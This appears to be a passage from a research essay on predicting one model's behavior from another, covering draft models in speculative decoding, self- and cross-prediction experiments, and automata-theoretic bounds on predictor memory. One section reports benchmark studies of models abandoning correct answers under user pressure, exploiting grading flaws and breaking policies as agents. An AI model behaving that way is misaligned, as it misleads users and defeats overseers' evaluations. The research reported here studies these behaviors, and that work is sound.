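Some tokens are harder to guess than others, however. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) give the exact rule in *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding*, which is to multiply the acceptance rates of the individual steps, each conditional on all earlier steps succeeding. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* that accepted runs tend to occur where the next token is fairly certain under the target model and to end where it is less certain.

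If easy tokens come in long stretches, long runs of accepted tokens are much more common than the table shows. Suppose half of all tokens have an acceptance rate of 0.99 and the other half 0.43, which still averages 0.71. If each kind comes in blocks of 20, a draft that starts at the beginning of a block has about a 41% chance of getting all 20 tokens accepted. If the two kinds alternate, the chance is only 0.02%.

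Acceptance could also fall as a text gets longer. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026), a study of separate draft models on long chains of reasoning, found that the rate stayed flat, though it tested only one family of targets. *Test-Time Speculation* (2026) found that acceptance fell for a draft trained specifically for Llama 3.1 8B. After 12,000 tokens, this draft gave the target's most likely token a probability of only 1 in 600, even though the target's predictions had become more certain. The paper attributes the decline to the draft's training on short texts. If so, the cause is the training and not the draft's size.

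Token-by-token acceptance is also a stricter test than comparing the probabilities of whole texts. If the target is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and the draft is a fair coin, the acceptance rate is 0.9 per flip, so the chance of 20 acceptances in a row is 12%. But the probabilities that the two coins give to sequences of 20 flips overlap by 66%, so an algorithm that checked whole sequences at once could accept far more of them. The figures in the table are therefore a lower limit on how closely the two models' longer texts agree.

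### Drafts trained for their targets

A draft model trained on its target's outputs is a student in the usual sense, so the result again depends on the loss. *LK Losses* (Samarin, Krutikov et al., 2026) illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. The curve that minimizes forward KL divergence overlaps the distribution by 50.2%, the one that minimizes reverse KL by 50.8%, and the one that minimizes total variation distance by 60.2%.

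Total variation distance is the loss with the right goal, but training drafts on it alone from random weights produced the worst results, behind KL divergence. The loss gives a very weak training signal at that starting point, so this is another case of optimization error. Samarin and colleagues therefore start mostly with KL divergence and shift toward total variation distance as acceptance improves.

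Their results cover targets from 8 to 685 billion parameters. The measure is acceptance length, the average number of tokens produced per run of the target, including the one that the target always supplies itself. The last column converts the lengths for the mixed loss into approximate rates per token, assuming that all steps are equally hard:

| Target | Acceptance length, KL loss | Acceptance length, mixed loss | Approximate acceptance rate |
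|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3.86 | 4.01 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 4.50 | 4.66 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 3.17 | 3.29 | 0.72 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 2.46 | 2.65 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 3.77 | 4.08 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 685 billion | 4.43 | 4.68 | 0.84 |

The larger Llama was easier to predict than the smaller one, but the larger gpt-oss was harder, so target size had no consistent effect even when drafts were trained for their targets. The comparison does not hold draft size fixed, though, because these drafts typically have 1–5% as many parameters as their targets. Samarin and colleagues suggest that capacity gaps explain why the mixed loss helped most with some of the largest targets.

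Xia and colleagues tested a separate draft model, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, on text from the 8-billion-parameter version. At a temperature of 1, training on KL divergence gave an average acceptance length of 5.00. A loss that rewards overlap across several consecutive tokens gave 5.75 with the same draft model and training text, so part of the draft model's shortfall in random sampling came from its loss rather than its size. At a temperature of 0, the new loss had no advantage. The draft model could propose several alternative continuations at once, so these lengths can't be converted into a per-token acceptance rate.

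More data and more layers also help, with diminishing returns. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Speculative Decoding* that each tenfold increase in a draft's number of layers adds about 0.74 accepted tokens per run. Increasing the pretraining text from 1 billion to 100 billion tokens added 0.3. The speedup from *EAGLE-3* (2025), a widely used draft design, also kept growing with more training data.

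Published differences between designs are often misleading. Zhou and colleagues retrained six kinds of draft model on the same text. Among the four they tracked from the published versions to the retrained ones, the gap between the fastest and slowest shrank by two thirds on school math problems. Acceptance length also depended heavily on the kind of text. With one design and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 target at a temperature of 1, it was 4.7 on the more predictable half of their tasks and 3.2 on the other half.

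### Drafts that read the target's internal states

Most recent drafts, including those of Samarin and colleagues and all six kinds that Zhou and colleagues compared, use both the text and the target's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally for each token. *Efficient and Robust Drafting with Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) argues that standalone drafts often have lower acceptance rates because they lack this information. In *DFlash* (2026), drafts that read hidden states from five of the target's layers consistently had longer accepted runs than drafts that read three.

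Access to the target's hidden state makes the draft model's task much easier. By the time the draft starts, the target has processed the text so far and used its last hidden state to choose the next token. The draft receives both that token and the hidden state, so it only has to predict what comes one step later. The full-size target has already done most of the work of interpreting the text, and the draft gets the result as input.

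*Improving Tail-Augmented Speculative Drafting with Hidden State Mixing and Gradient Detach* (2026) reports how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepts tokens guessed by its built-in draft model. At a temperature of 0, it accepts about 87% of first guesses. It accepts the second guess only about 63% of the time when the first is right, and the third about 44% of the time when the first two are right. The draft model has to make these later guesses from its own states, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro has not yet processed the drafted tokens. A procedure called boosting raises the rates for second and third guesses to about 80% without changing the rate for first guesses, so much of the decline came from how the draft model had learned to continue from its own states.

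High acceptance rates for such drafts show that a small network can extend a large network's computation by a few tokens, but not that it could have predicted the large network from its output alone. A learner that can only observe a peer's behavior is like a standalone draft, and ready-made standalone drafts mostly reached acceptance rates between 0.5 and 0.8. A learner that could also read the peer's internal states might predict its next step much better without being able to model the peer itself.

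## Models asked what another model will do

A draft model predicts a larger model's output by writing its own continuation of the same text. Researchers can also ask a model directly what another model would do with a given prompt, which is called cross-prediction. They usually compare the results with self-prediction, in which a model answers the same questions about itself.

### Two predictors with the same records

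Most later work builds on or disputes an experiment by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. It had four steps:

1. The researchers gave a target model many prompts and recorded its answers at a temperature of 0.
2. They turned each answer into a question about one of its properties. If the prompt was to continue the sequence "1, 4, 6", the question might be whether the target's next number would be even or odd.
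3. They trained the target on the correct answers to 30,000 such questions, and trained a second model on the same number and mix of questions about the target.
4. They tested both models on questions from datasets that neither had trained on.

The questions were about properties of the target's answer because a model asked for the whole answer could just respond to the prompt instead of predicting the target. Neither model could write out its reasoning before answering.

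| Target | Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Llama 70B | 48.5% |
| Llama 70B | GPT-4o | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 70B | 36.6% |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama 17 points less accurately than Llama predicted itself. Llama predicted GPT-4o 13 points less accurately than GPT-4o predicted itself. Llama's lower capability could explain the second gap but not the first, so a difference in size or capability can't be the whole cause. For GPT-3.5, the weakest model, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 points.

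More data did not close the gap. In a separate test, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from estimation error, at least of the kind that more of the same data would reduce. The plateau does not show whether GPT-4o was unable to represent Llama's behavior or whether fine-tuning failed to teach it to. Some of the shortfall may also come from poor transfer between tasks, because the test used kinds of prompts that were not in training. However, the advantage for self-prediction also appeared on the training tasks.

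These accuracies are not comparable to the acceptance rates of draft models, which look much better. Much ordinary text is easy to continue, whereas Binder and colleagues chose prompts that different models tend to answer differently.

### Why self-prediction has an advantage

Even the targets mispredicted their own behavior more than half the time. Randomness doesn't explain the errors, because the answers were recorded at a temperature of 0. Each target's weights fully specified the function it had to predict. The difficulty was in running that function and working out a property of the result before writing a single token. Demski and Garrabrant's argument depends on this distinction between storing a model and running it.

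Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might first work out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why self-prediction failed when the response itself would be long. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response.

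*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) agrees that the results are consistent with a model simulating its own computation. A model can do this without separate knowledge about itself. If models do this, the self-prediction score is a poor benchmark for an outside observer, who has the target's record but not its weights.

A further experiment measured how accurately predictors estimated the probabilities of different answers, using the second character of an animal's name. Llama's average error was 23.0 before training and 8.7 after training on its own record. Cross-prediction training reduced the error only to 21.3. The records contained each target's most likely answers but no probabilities, so the self-trained model must have used information from elsewhere that the observer lacked.

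In the other experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior after its self-prediction training by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time, although it had received no new training questions about itself. An observer that had learned from records of GPT-4o's old behavior would have needed new records to predict the new behavior. A learner has the same problem when its peers are still learning, because its records of them go out of date.

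The advantage disappeared for one behavior, whether Llama would abandon its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted it with 76.5%, against a baseline of 50%. Giving in to doubt may be a general tendency that can be predicted fairly well from a record of Llama's behavior, while the second character of an answer depends on the exact answer.

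### Similar models predict each other better

GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways besides capability. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that such differences could produce an apparent advantage for self-prediction. If similar models predict each other well, a model will predict itself best even without special access to its own workings, because it is more similar to itself than to any other model.

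They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, without any fine-tuning. For each item, they took two measurements from every model:

- its actual preference between two sentences or two next words, calculated from the probabilities it gave them;
- its stated preference when asked which was better.

They then correlated each model's stated preferences with every model's actual preferences. If models have special access to themselves, a model's statements should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model. The test was demanding because the collection included pairs trained the same way from different random starting weights.

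The more similar two models' probabilities were, the better one model's statements matched the other's probabilities. After accounting for this similarity, the researchers found that a model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's. This held for grammar judgments and word prediction, including on nonsense sentences with no correct answer.

The evidence is limited as a test of cross-prediction because the questions were about language, and no model had to predict another. The correlations were also low, never above 0.25 for grammar even within one model, so a self-advantage would be hard to detect. But the study offers an explanation, unrelated to size, for GPT-4o's poor predictions of Llama. It also found that larger models' statements matched larger models' probabilities better, which the researchers attribute to larger models being better predictors.

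In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) did find that, without fine-tuning, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The tasks included predicting a particular word of a future answer and predicting a choice in an ethical dilemma. But the average includes other models that may be quite dissimilar to the one being predicted, so the result would be the same if models were simply better at predicting models similar to themselves.

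*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to reconcile these findings. A model predicts itself best because it can use its own learned abstractions, but this does not require any awareness of how it processes information. On this view, how well a learner can predict a peer depends partly on how many abstractions they share, and equal size does not guarantee that they share many. (Theories of how similar agents reason about one another take this idea further.)

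### When an outsider predicts better

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. In one example, adding a short misleading statement to a math problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, but both models predicted their answers would stay the same.

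High accuracy on such questions can mean very little. If the target model's answers change in only 5% of cases, a model that always predicts no change will be right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much better each model predicted than a simple rule based only on the target's overall tendencies.

In one study, researchers trained several models to estimate how likely an edit was to change a target model's answer, and compared predictors on the same target. The stronger Qwen3-8B could beat Llama 3.1 8B at predicting Llama's own behavior, even though the two models are about the same size. But a comparison of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did show an advantage for self-prediction. The researchers conclude that success depends at least as much on the predictor's general ability as on whether it is predicting itself.

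*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes another outside predictor that does well, a language model trained on the records of many other models to predict whether each would answer a question correctly. It outperformed models trained only to predict their own correctness, and its forecasts were better than the confidence that much larger models expressed in their own answers. It also predicted other models at least as well as it predicted itself. Correctness depends heavily on how hard the question is, so a predictor can learn much of what it needs from any model's record.

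### The average of other models as a predictor

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how much models have in common across nine evaluations of behaviors such as giving in to pressure, exploiting flaws in a grading scheme and breaking rules while acting as agents. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models, running each frontier model with and without extra reasoning, for a total of 12 entries from six laboratories.

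Each evaluation divided behavior into conditions. In the test of giving in to pressure, for instance, a condition was an academic subject, and the measured rate was how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The researchers correlated predicted rates with measured rates across conditions, so a score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated:

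| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Target's report about itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Target's prediction about itself, given its own past rates | 0.19 |
| Target's prediction about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Prediction by another model, Claude Sonnet 4, given the target's past rates | 0.28 |
| Target's prediction about capable AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
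| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

Models seemed to know something about how AI assistants behave but very little about how individual assistants differ. Their predictions from the exact questions correlated at 0.27 with their own behavior and at 0.25 with other models' behavior. Frontier models' reports about themselves were not detectably more accurate than smaller models' reports, though the margin of error was too wide to rule out a modest advantage.

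The most accurate predictor in the table forecasts a target model's rate of a behavior by averaging the rates of other models. It contains no model of the target. A learner among peers could similarly predict an unfamiliar peer from how others acted in the same situation. It would need enough capacity to record and average behavior, but not enough to represent any peer's full decision process, so its predictions could be useful without realizability.

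How much it helps depends on the behavior. The correlation was 0.89 for exploiting flaws in grading and 0.83 for answering questions correctly, but only 0.30 for a test of harmful behavior by agents. On one of two tests of whether agents broke policies, it was −0.09. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation was specific to each model with the formula

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

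Here r is the correlation between a model's behavior and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given measurement noise. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the model-specific share is 0.56. The estimates ranged from about 0.04 for answering questions correctly to about 0.97 for the policy tests. When the share is high, a learner has to model the particular peer it is predicting.

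In a single test, a correlation of 0.53 would mean that the average accounted for only about 28% of the variance in the target's rates. Correlation also ignores whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall. If other models give in 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in three situations and the target gives in 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, the correlation is perfect but every forecast is at least 30 percentage points too low. Even correct rates would not show what the target will do on a particular occasion.

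The method also requires already knowing how other agents behave in the same conditions. Today's language models learn from overlapping text through similar training methods, so the behavior of some is probably unusually useful for predicting the behavior of others. Averaging the behavior of agents with different origins might be much less informative.

Training a model on a record of its own behavior improved its self-prediction only for the behavior the training covered. The training also changed that behavior, so the model's self-descriptions partly matched the model as it was before training. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because a correct self-description would have to describe the model as it is after learning the description.

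### Weaker models predicting stronger ones

Very few studies directly test how well weaker models predict stronger ones. One has Llama predict GPT-4o, but it covers only that pair, and the two models are quite different. A cleaner test would train predictors of several sizes on the same target's recorded behavior, repeat this for targets of several sizes, and keep the models otherwise as similar as possible.

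*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest relevant comparison, with five predictor models and 18 target models. The predictor received a target's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and then predicted the target's answer for a case that differed in one or two details. In a second version, the predictor also received the target's explanation of its original answer.

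| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% |

Stronger predictors were more accurate, but stronger targets were not harder to predict. Without explanations, predictors averaged 65.7% accuracy on the smallest Qwen3 target and 71.2% on the largest. Their average rose from 63.8% to 71.0% across the Gemma 3 family, and was 72.5% on GPT-5.2 and 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.5. Gemma 3 1B, one of the weakest models, was the hardest target to predict.

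These averages include both weak predictors with strong targets and strong predictors with weak targets, so they do not isolate the first case, which matters most here. But the pattern across targets was broadly the same for all five predictors. The two strongest predictors answered only about a sixth as many questions as the others, so the comparison between predictors is less exact than the comparison between targets.

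Many of the errors came from the predictors. Without an explanation, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases in which the target's answer stayed the same. The targets' randomness mattered much less. Mayne and colleagues calculated the limit for an ideal predictor that always names the target's most likely answer. Their figures imply that it would be about 94% accurate when the target is Qwen3-32B and 97% when it is Gemma 3 27B. Real predictors averaged 81% on each, even with explanations.

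Explanations helped partly because they came from the target itself. When the researchers replaced them with explanations from a different model that had given the same answer, predictors benefited less, even if the different model was stronger. A model's explanation of its own answer can therefore contain information that another model's explanation lacks. Self-reports were weak in Blandfort and Pawar's study, but there the models estimated their general tendencies, while here they explained a particular decision. Still, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

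*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) covers part of the question. It reports that small models' predictions on a task can correlate highly with large models' predictions even when the small models do no better than random guessing. A small model can therefore contain information about a larger one without matching its ability, although a high correlation does not mean the two give the same answers.

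*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests whether forecasters can predict if a model will start to misbehave after training on a given dataset. In one version, the forecaster, which can be a frontier model, receives as evidence the outcomes for strictly weaker models trained on the same data. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains forecasters on records of a reasoning model, but to predict summary statistics, such as how likely the model is to repeat an answer if run again. Neither design tests whether a weaker model can reproduce a stronger one's choices.

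### Coherence makes capable models easier to predict

Stronger targets may not be harder to predict, partly because they are more consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single number summarizing a model's belief about a case could predict its answers to many different questions.

The researchers used three kinds of case: patients who might have kidney disease, players in the deception game Werewolf, and social science experiments with unknown results. There were 500 cases of each kind, and a model answered 16 questions about each case. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision under stated conditions. A model might be told to act if the probability was above one third, to decide given that missing a true case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or to decide whether to take a bet that paid two to one. These three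 instructions are equivalent for someone who wants the best average outcome.

In one version of their formula, the chance that a model acts depends on its belief z and the threshold τ:

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of τ)

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant α allows for a general tendency to act, and β measures how sharply the model responds to the threshold. Suppose α is 0 and the threshold τ is one third. With β at 1, a model acts 33% of the time when its belief is 20% and 67% of the time when its belief is 50%. With β at 4, those rates become 6% and 94%, so an observer who knows the model's belief can predict nearly all its decisions.

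Smolin and Wilder inferred each belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. The difference was especially clear when the formula was applied to a new framing of the decision or a new kind of case. Weaker models often chose differently when a decision was presented as a bet, while the strongest models largely did not.

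Part of a model's behavior can therefore become easier to predict as the model becomes more capable, even with a very simple predictor. But the observer took the target's belief from the target's own answers. If a target's answer puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 40%, a much weaker model can work out that the target will recommend a test if the threshold for testing is one third. The experiment did not require the observer to work out the target's 40% figure from the patient's records, which is harder.

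*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found a similar pattern in the benchmark scores of 84 models. A statistical method that filled in missing scores was more accurate for higher-scoring models. It was also more accurate when the data included a model with strongly correlated scores or models released around the same time. Scores close to the maximum have less room to vary, which may explain some of the advantage for higher-scoring models.

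Coherence also has limits within a single model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. Predictions of a model's decisions were generally better, sometimes substantially, when the evidence came from the same line of reasoning as the decision. An observer that knows a peer's usual beliefs may therefore still mispredict a particular decision unless it can see the peer's reasoning.

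## How large a predictor must be compared with what it predicts

Experiments on cross-prediction compare particular models after particular training, so they cannot show how large a predictor has to be in principle. Mathematicians have proved several results on this question, and the answer depends on what the predictor starts with. Suppose an agent repeatedly works through a fixed list of 1,000 coin flips. A predictor that already has the list can run a copy of the agent, and it only needs to keep track of its place in the list, as the agent does. A predictor without the list needs enough memory to store whichever of the 2^1,000 possible lists the agent uses.

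Copying a known agent takes about as much program and memory as the agent uses. Most of the theorems concern the harder task of learning to predict any agent up to a given size.

### Program length

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) measures size by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. Switching to a different programming language changes this length by at most a constant. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 forever has very low complexity. A list of 1,000 random coin flips repeated forever typically has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, because the program has to contain the flips.

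A predictor, also a program, receives the sequence so far and guesses the next bit. It has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. Legg allowed predictors unlimited computing time, storage and data.

Predicting a single known sequence takes hardly more program than producing it. The predictor counts the bits so far, runs the sequence's program until it has produced one more, and outputs that bit. Legg proved that a predictor for every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits needs a program only slightly longer than n bits. It works in three steps:

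1. The predictor contains a number h, which is how many programs of up to n bits go on producing output forever.
2. After k observed bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have each produced k + 1 bits.
3. It chooses a program whose first k bits match the observations and predicts that program's next bit.

The predictor needs to know h, the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever, because no general method can determine whether a program that has stopped producing output will ever start again. If it knows h, it can stop waiting once h programs have produced enough output. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits, so h takes about n + 1 bits to write down, plus roughly 2 log₂ n bits to mark where the number ends. Eventually only the h endless programs have produced enough output to be counted, and any that still match the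 observations produce the same sequence, so the predictor makes no more mistakes.

A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity not much below n. For any predictor, one can build a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. If a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat, this sequence is 101010…. A program for such a sequence needs only the predictor and a fixed number c of extra bits to flip its guesses, so the sequence's complexity is at most c bits more than the predictor's. The predictor never learns this sequence, so the sequence's complexity must be above n and the predictor's must be above n − c. Random guessing doesn't help, because the sequence can always continue with the bit that the predictor is less likely to guess.

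In program length, then, learning any agent up to a given complexity takes hardly more than copying the most complex of them.

### Complex sequences that are easy to learn

A predictor can be simpler than the sequences it learns. A short program that looks for repeating blocks will learn the list of 1,000 flips, and would do equally well on a repeating list of a billion. The program doesn't need to contain the information in the list because it gets that from the observations. Legg's simplest example is a predictor that always guesses 0. It learns every sequence that ends in an unbroken run of zeros, however complex the beginning.

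Some sequences require a predictor about as complex as they are, but Legg showed that such sequences are practically impossible to compute. A single predictor of fixed size can learn any sequence for which some program produces the first n bits in fewer than 2^n steps for all large enough n. This covers the behavior of any deterministic agent that acts within a reasonable time. But the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. After 100 observations, that is about 6 × 10^60 steps, so a real learner could not use it.

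The lower bound still holds when computing time counts toward complexity. Flipping a predictor's guesses takes hardly more time or storage than running the predictor, so a predictor with limited resources cannot learn every agent that has slightly more resources. The matching upper bound does not carry over, because it depends on running exponentially many programs. The agent that defeats the predictor runs a copy of it, which an ordinary agent could do only if it had learned a great deal about its predictor.

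### Automata that play matching pennies

Game theorists measure memory with a simpler agent, the finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states. Each state determines a move, and the current state and the other player's move together determine the next state. The automaton retains only its current state, so n states amount to log₂ n bits of memory.

The standard example is matching pennies, also known as odds and evens. Two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The predictor wins a point if the choices match, and its opponent wins a point if they differ. If both choose at random, each wins half the rounds on average, and neither can do better by changing only its own strategy.

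Suppose a two-state opponent starts with heads and then always plays the opposite of the predictor's last move. A two-state predictor wins every round by starting with heads and then alternating between tails and heads. In general, n states are enough to beat a known opponent with n states, and some opponents require all n. If only the opponent's starting state is unknown, n² states are enough, according to Makarov (2020) in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*. His tests with up to four states suggest that n may be enough in this case too.

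A much smaller predictor can fail even against a known opponent. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman proves that if m log m is negligible compared with n, there is a fixed list of n moves that no predictor with m states can guess much better than chance, however often the opponent repeats it.

### A somewhat larger memory gives no lasting advantage

Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asked how large the predictor must be to benefit from its opponent's limited size. Each player chooses an automaton before the game, possibly at random. The opponent's automaton has n states and the predictor's has Q(n). The payoff is the average over infinitely many rounds.

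Ben-Porath studied repeated zero-sum games between an automaton with n states and a predictor with Q(n) ≥ n states. He proved that if ln Q(n) / n tends to zero as n grows, the payoff under best play tends to the value of a single round. In matching pennies, this means the predictor's share of wins tends to one half. The condition holds for every polynomial Q(n), so the advantage of a polynomially larger predictor disappears in the limit as both automata grow.

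Neyman gives a short proof. The opponent flips n coins before the game, then repeats the results forever, which takes n states. During each pass through the list, the predictor's guesses depend only on its state at the start of the pass and the flips it has seen since. Let n be 1,000. From any one starting state, the chance of guessing at least 60% of the flips correctly is at most about two in a billion. If the predictor has a million states, the square of the opponent's number, the chance that any of them does this well is at most 0.2%. The predictor is therefore almost certain to stay below 60% on every pass, however long the game lasts. A million states hold only 20 bits of memory, far too little to store 1,000 flips between passes. As n grows, the chance of success from any one state shrinks exponentially, so the predictor needs exponentially many states to have a good chance of reaching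 60%.

Ben-Porath's other theorem shows that a predictor can do as well as if it saw every move in advance, provided its number of states, Q(n), is at least n times the number of different automata with n states. The number of such automata grows roughly like e^(cn ln n) for some constant c. The predictor goes through the possible opponents one by one, playing perfectly against each until a loss rules it out, so in matching pennies it eventually wins every round.

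### The threshold near 2^n states

For matching pennies against an opponent with n states, Ben-Porath's method requires n^(2n+2) × 2^n states. Makarov reduced this to 2^n times a polynomial in n. Once his predictor wins every round, the opponent loses every round, so the predictor only has to match how the opponent behaves after losing. There are far fewer patterns of such behavior than automata. The predictor contains many copies of each pattern in a random order and moves on to the next copy whenever it loses a round. Makarov proved that some ordering works against every opponent with n states.

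He also proved that roughly 2^n states are necessary. Suppose one opponent repeats heads, heads, tails as long as it keeps losing, and another repeats heads, tails, tails. To beat either one forever, the predictor must settle into a loop of states that plays that opponent's moves. The two loops cannot share a state, because each state has only one successor after a win. The predictor therefore needs at least three states for each loop, or six in total. For any n, this argument gives a minimum equal to the number of n-move lists that are not repetitions of a shorter list.

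The table shows this minimum for three sizes of opponent, along with the memory that each of the two constructions would use:

| Opponent's states | Opponent's memory | Minimum states for the predictor | Minimum memory | Memory in Makarov's construction | Memory in Ben-Porath's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 990 | 10 bits | 30 bits | 83 bits |
| 20 | 4.3 bits | 1,047,540 | 20 bits | 44 bits | 202 bits |
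| 40 | 5.3 bits | 1,099,510,578,960 | 40 bits | 68 bits | 476 bits |

Makarov presents the result as an improvement on Ben-Porath's for this one game, but earlier and more general proofs had already located the threshold. Neyman's theorem on two-player zero-sum games implies that slightly more than 2^n states are enough in matching pennies if the predictor may choose its automaton at random and only has to win nearly every round. In *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, Neyman and Spencer (2008) then found how many states a predictor needs to succeed whatever the payoffs are. The threshold is near a^n, where a is the number of moves available to the player who has fewer. Makarov's predictor is a single fixed automaton that beats every opponent in all but finitely many rounds.

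### Memory, rules and computing time

Storing one of 2^n states takes only n bits of memory, so counting states makes the predictor's task look harder than it is. An opponent that repeats a sequence of 1,000 coin flips uses 10 bits of memory to keep its place, but its rules also contain the 1,000 bits of the sequence. The predictor starts without the sequence and has to store it in memory. It therefore needs exponentially more memory than its opponent, but only about as much as the information it has to learn about the opponent's rules.

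A similar result holds for players who remember only the most recent rounds. Neyman recounts a 1988 theorem by Ehud Lehrer showing that a player gains no lasting advantage over an opponent who remembers n rounds unless the player remembers a number of rounds exponential in n. A rule based on the last n rounds can specify a separate move for each possible history of that length, so the player may have exponentially many moves to learn.

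A predictor can have 2^n states without needing 2^n steps of computation. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang describe a program that beats every finite automaton at matching pennies. The rounds and computing time it needs grow only polynomially with the opponent's number of states. The program repeatedly plays a test sequence and uses the responses to recognize the opponent's current state. For each response, it builds up a list of moves that win from there. If a listed move loses, the same response must have come from two different states, so the program lengthens the test sequence to tell them apart. Against an opponent with 40 states, this happens at most 780 times. Once a list of winning moves is long enough, the program finds the repeating cycle in it and plays that cycle forever.

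With unlimited memory and computing time, a predictor can keep track of every automaton that fits the game so far and guess the move that most of them would make next. Each mistake rules out at least half of them, so a predictor facing a 40-state automaton makes at most 471 mistakes.

In other games, an opponent can hide some of its behavior. Fortnow and Whang construct a prisoner's dilemma opponent with n states that defects until the other player makes a particular sequence of n − 1 moves. Finding that sequence can take more than 2^(n−1) rounds, or about 550 billion when n is 40. Until then, a predictor that always expects defection makes no mistakes, even though it has not learned how the opponent responds to that sequence.

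### Prediction with too little memory

A predictor below the threshold can still do much better than chance. Neyman, in *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*, gives an exact formula for opponents that do not react to the predictor's moves. Suppose the opponent has n states and the predictor has θn bits of memory, with θ between 0 and 1. In matching pennies, the share q of rounds that the predictor can guess correctly when n is large satisfies

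1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q) = θ

| Predictor's memory as a share of n bits | Rounds guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 56% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 90% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% |

The same formula describes how accurately one can reconstruct a list of coin flips after compressing it into fewer bits. A predictor with half the memory needed to store the whole list could store half the flips and guess the rest, and it would be right 75% of the time. It can reach 89% by instead storing a compressed, slightly inaccurate version of the whole list.

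Neyman left open how well a predictor with an intermediate amount of memory can do against opponents that react. But Neyman and Spencer showed that a predictor with about 1.999^n states already wins nearly every round, so there is no sudden jump at 2^n. A learner may therefore predict its possible opponents well even if it cannot represent all of them exactly.

### Worst cases and real agents

The lower bounds apply to predictors that must work for every agent of a given size, including agents whose behavior is an arbitrary list of coin flips. Real agents usually have more structure. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) makes a similar distinction for learning in general. No learning method is best on average over all problems according to the "no free lunch" theorems, which weight all problems equally. Universal methods of induction avoid this conclusion by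 giving more weight to structured problems.

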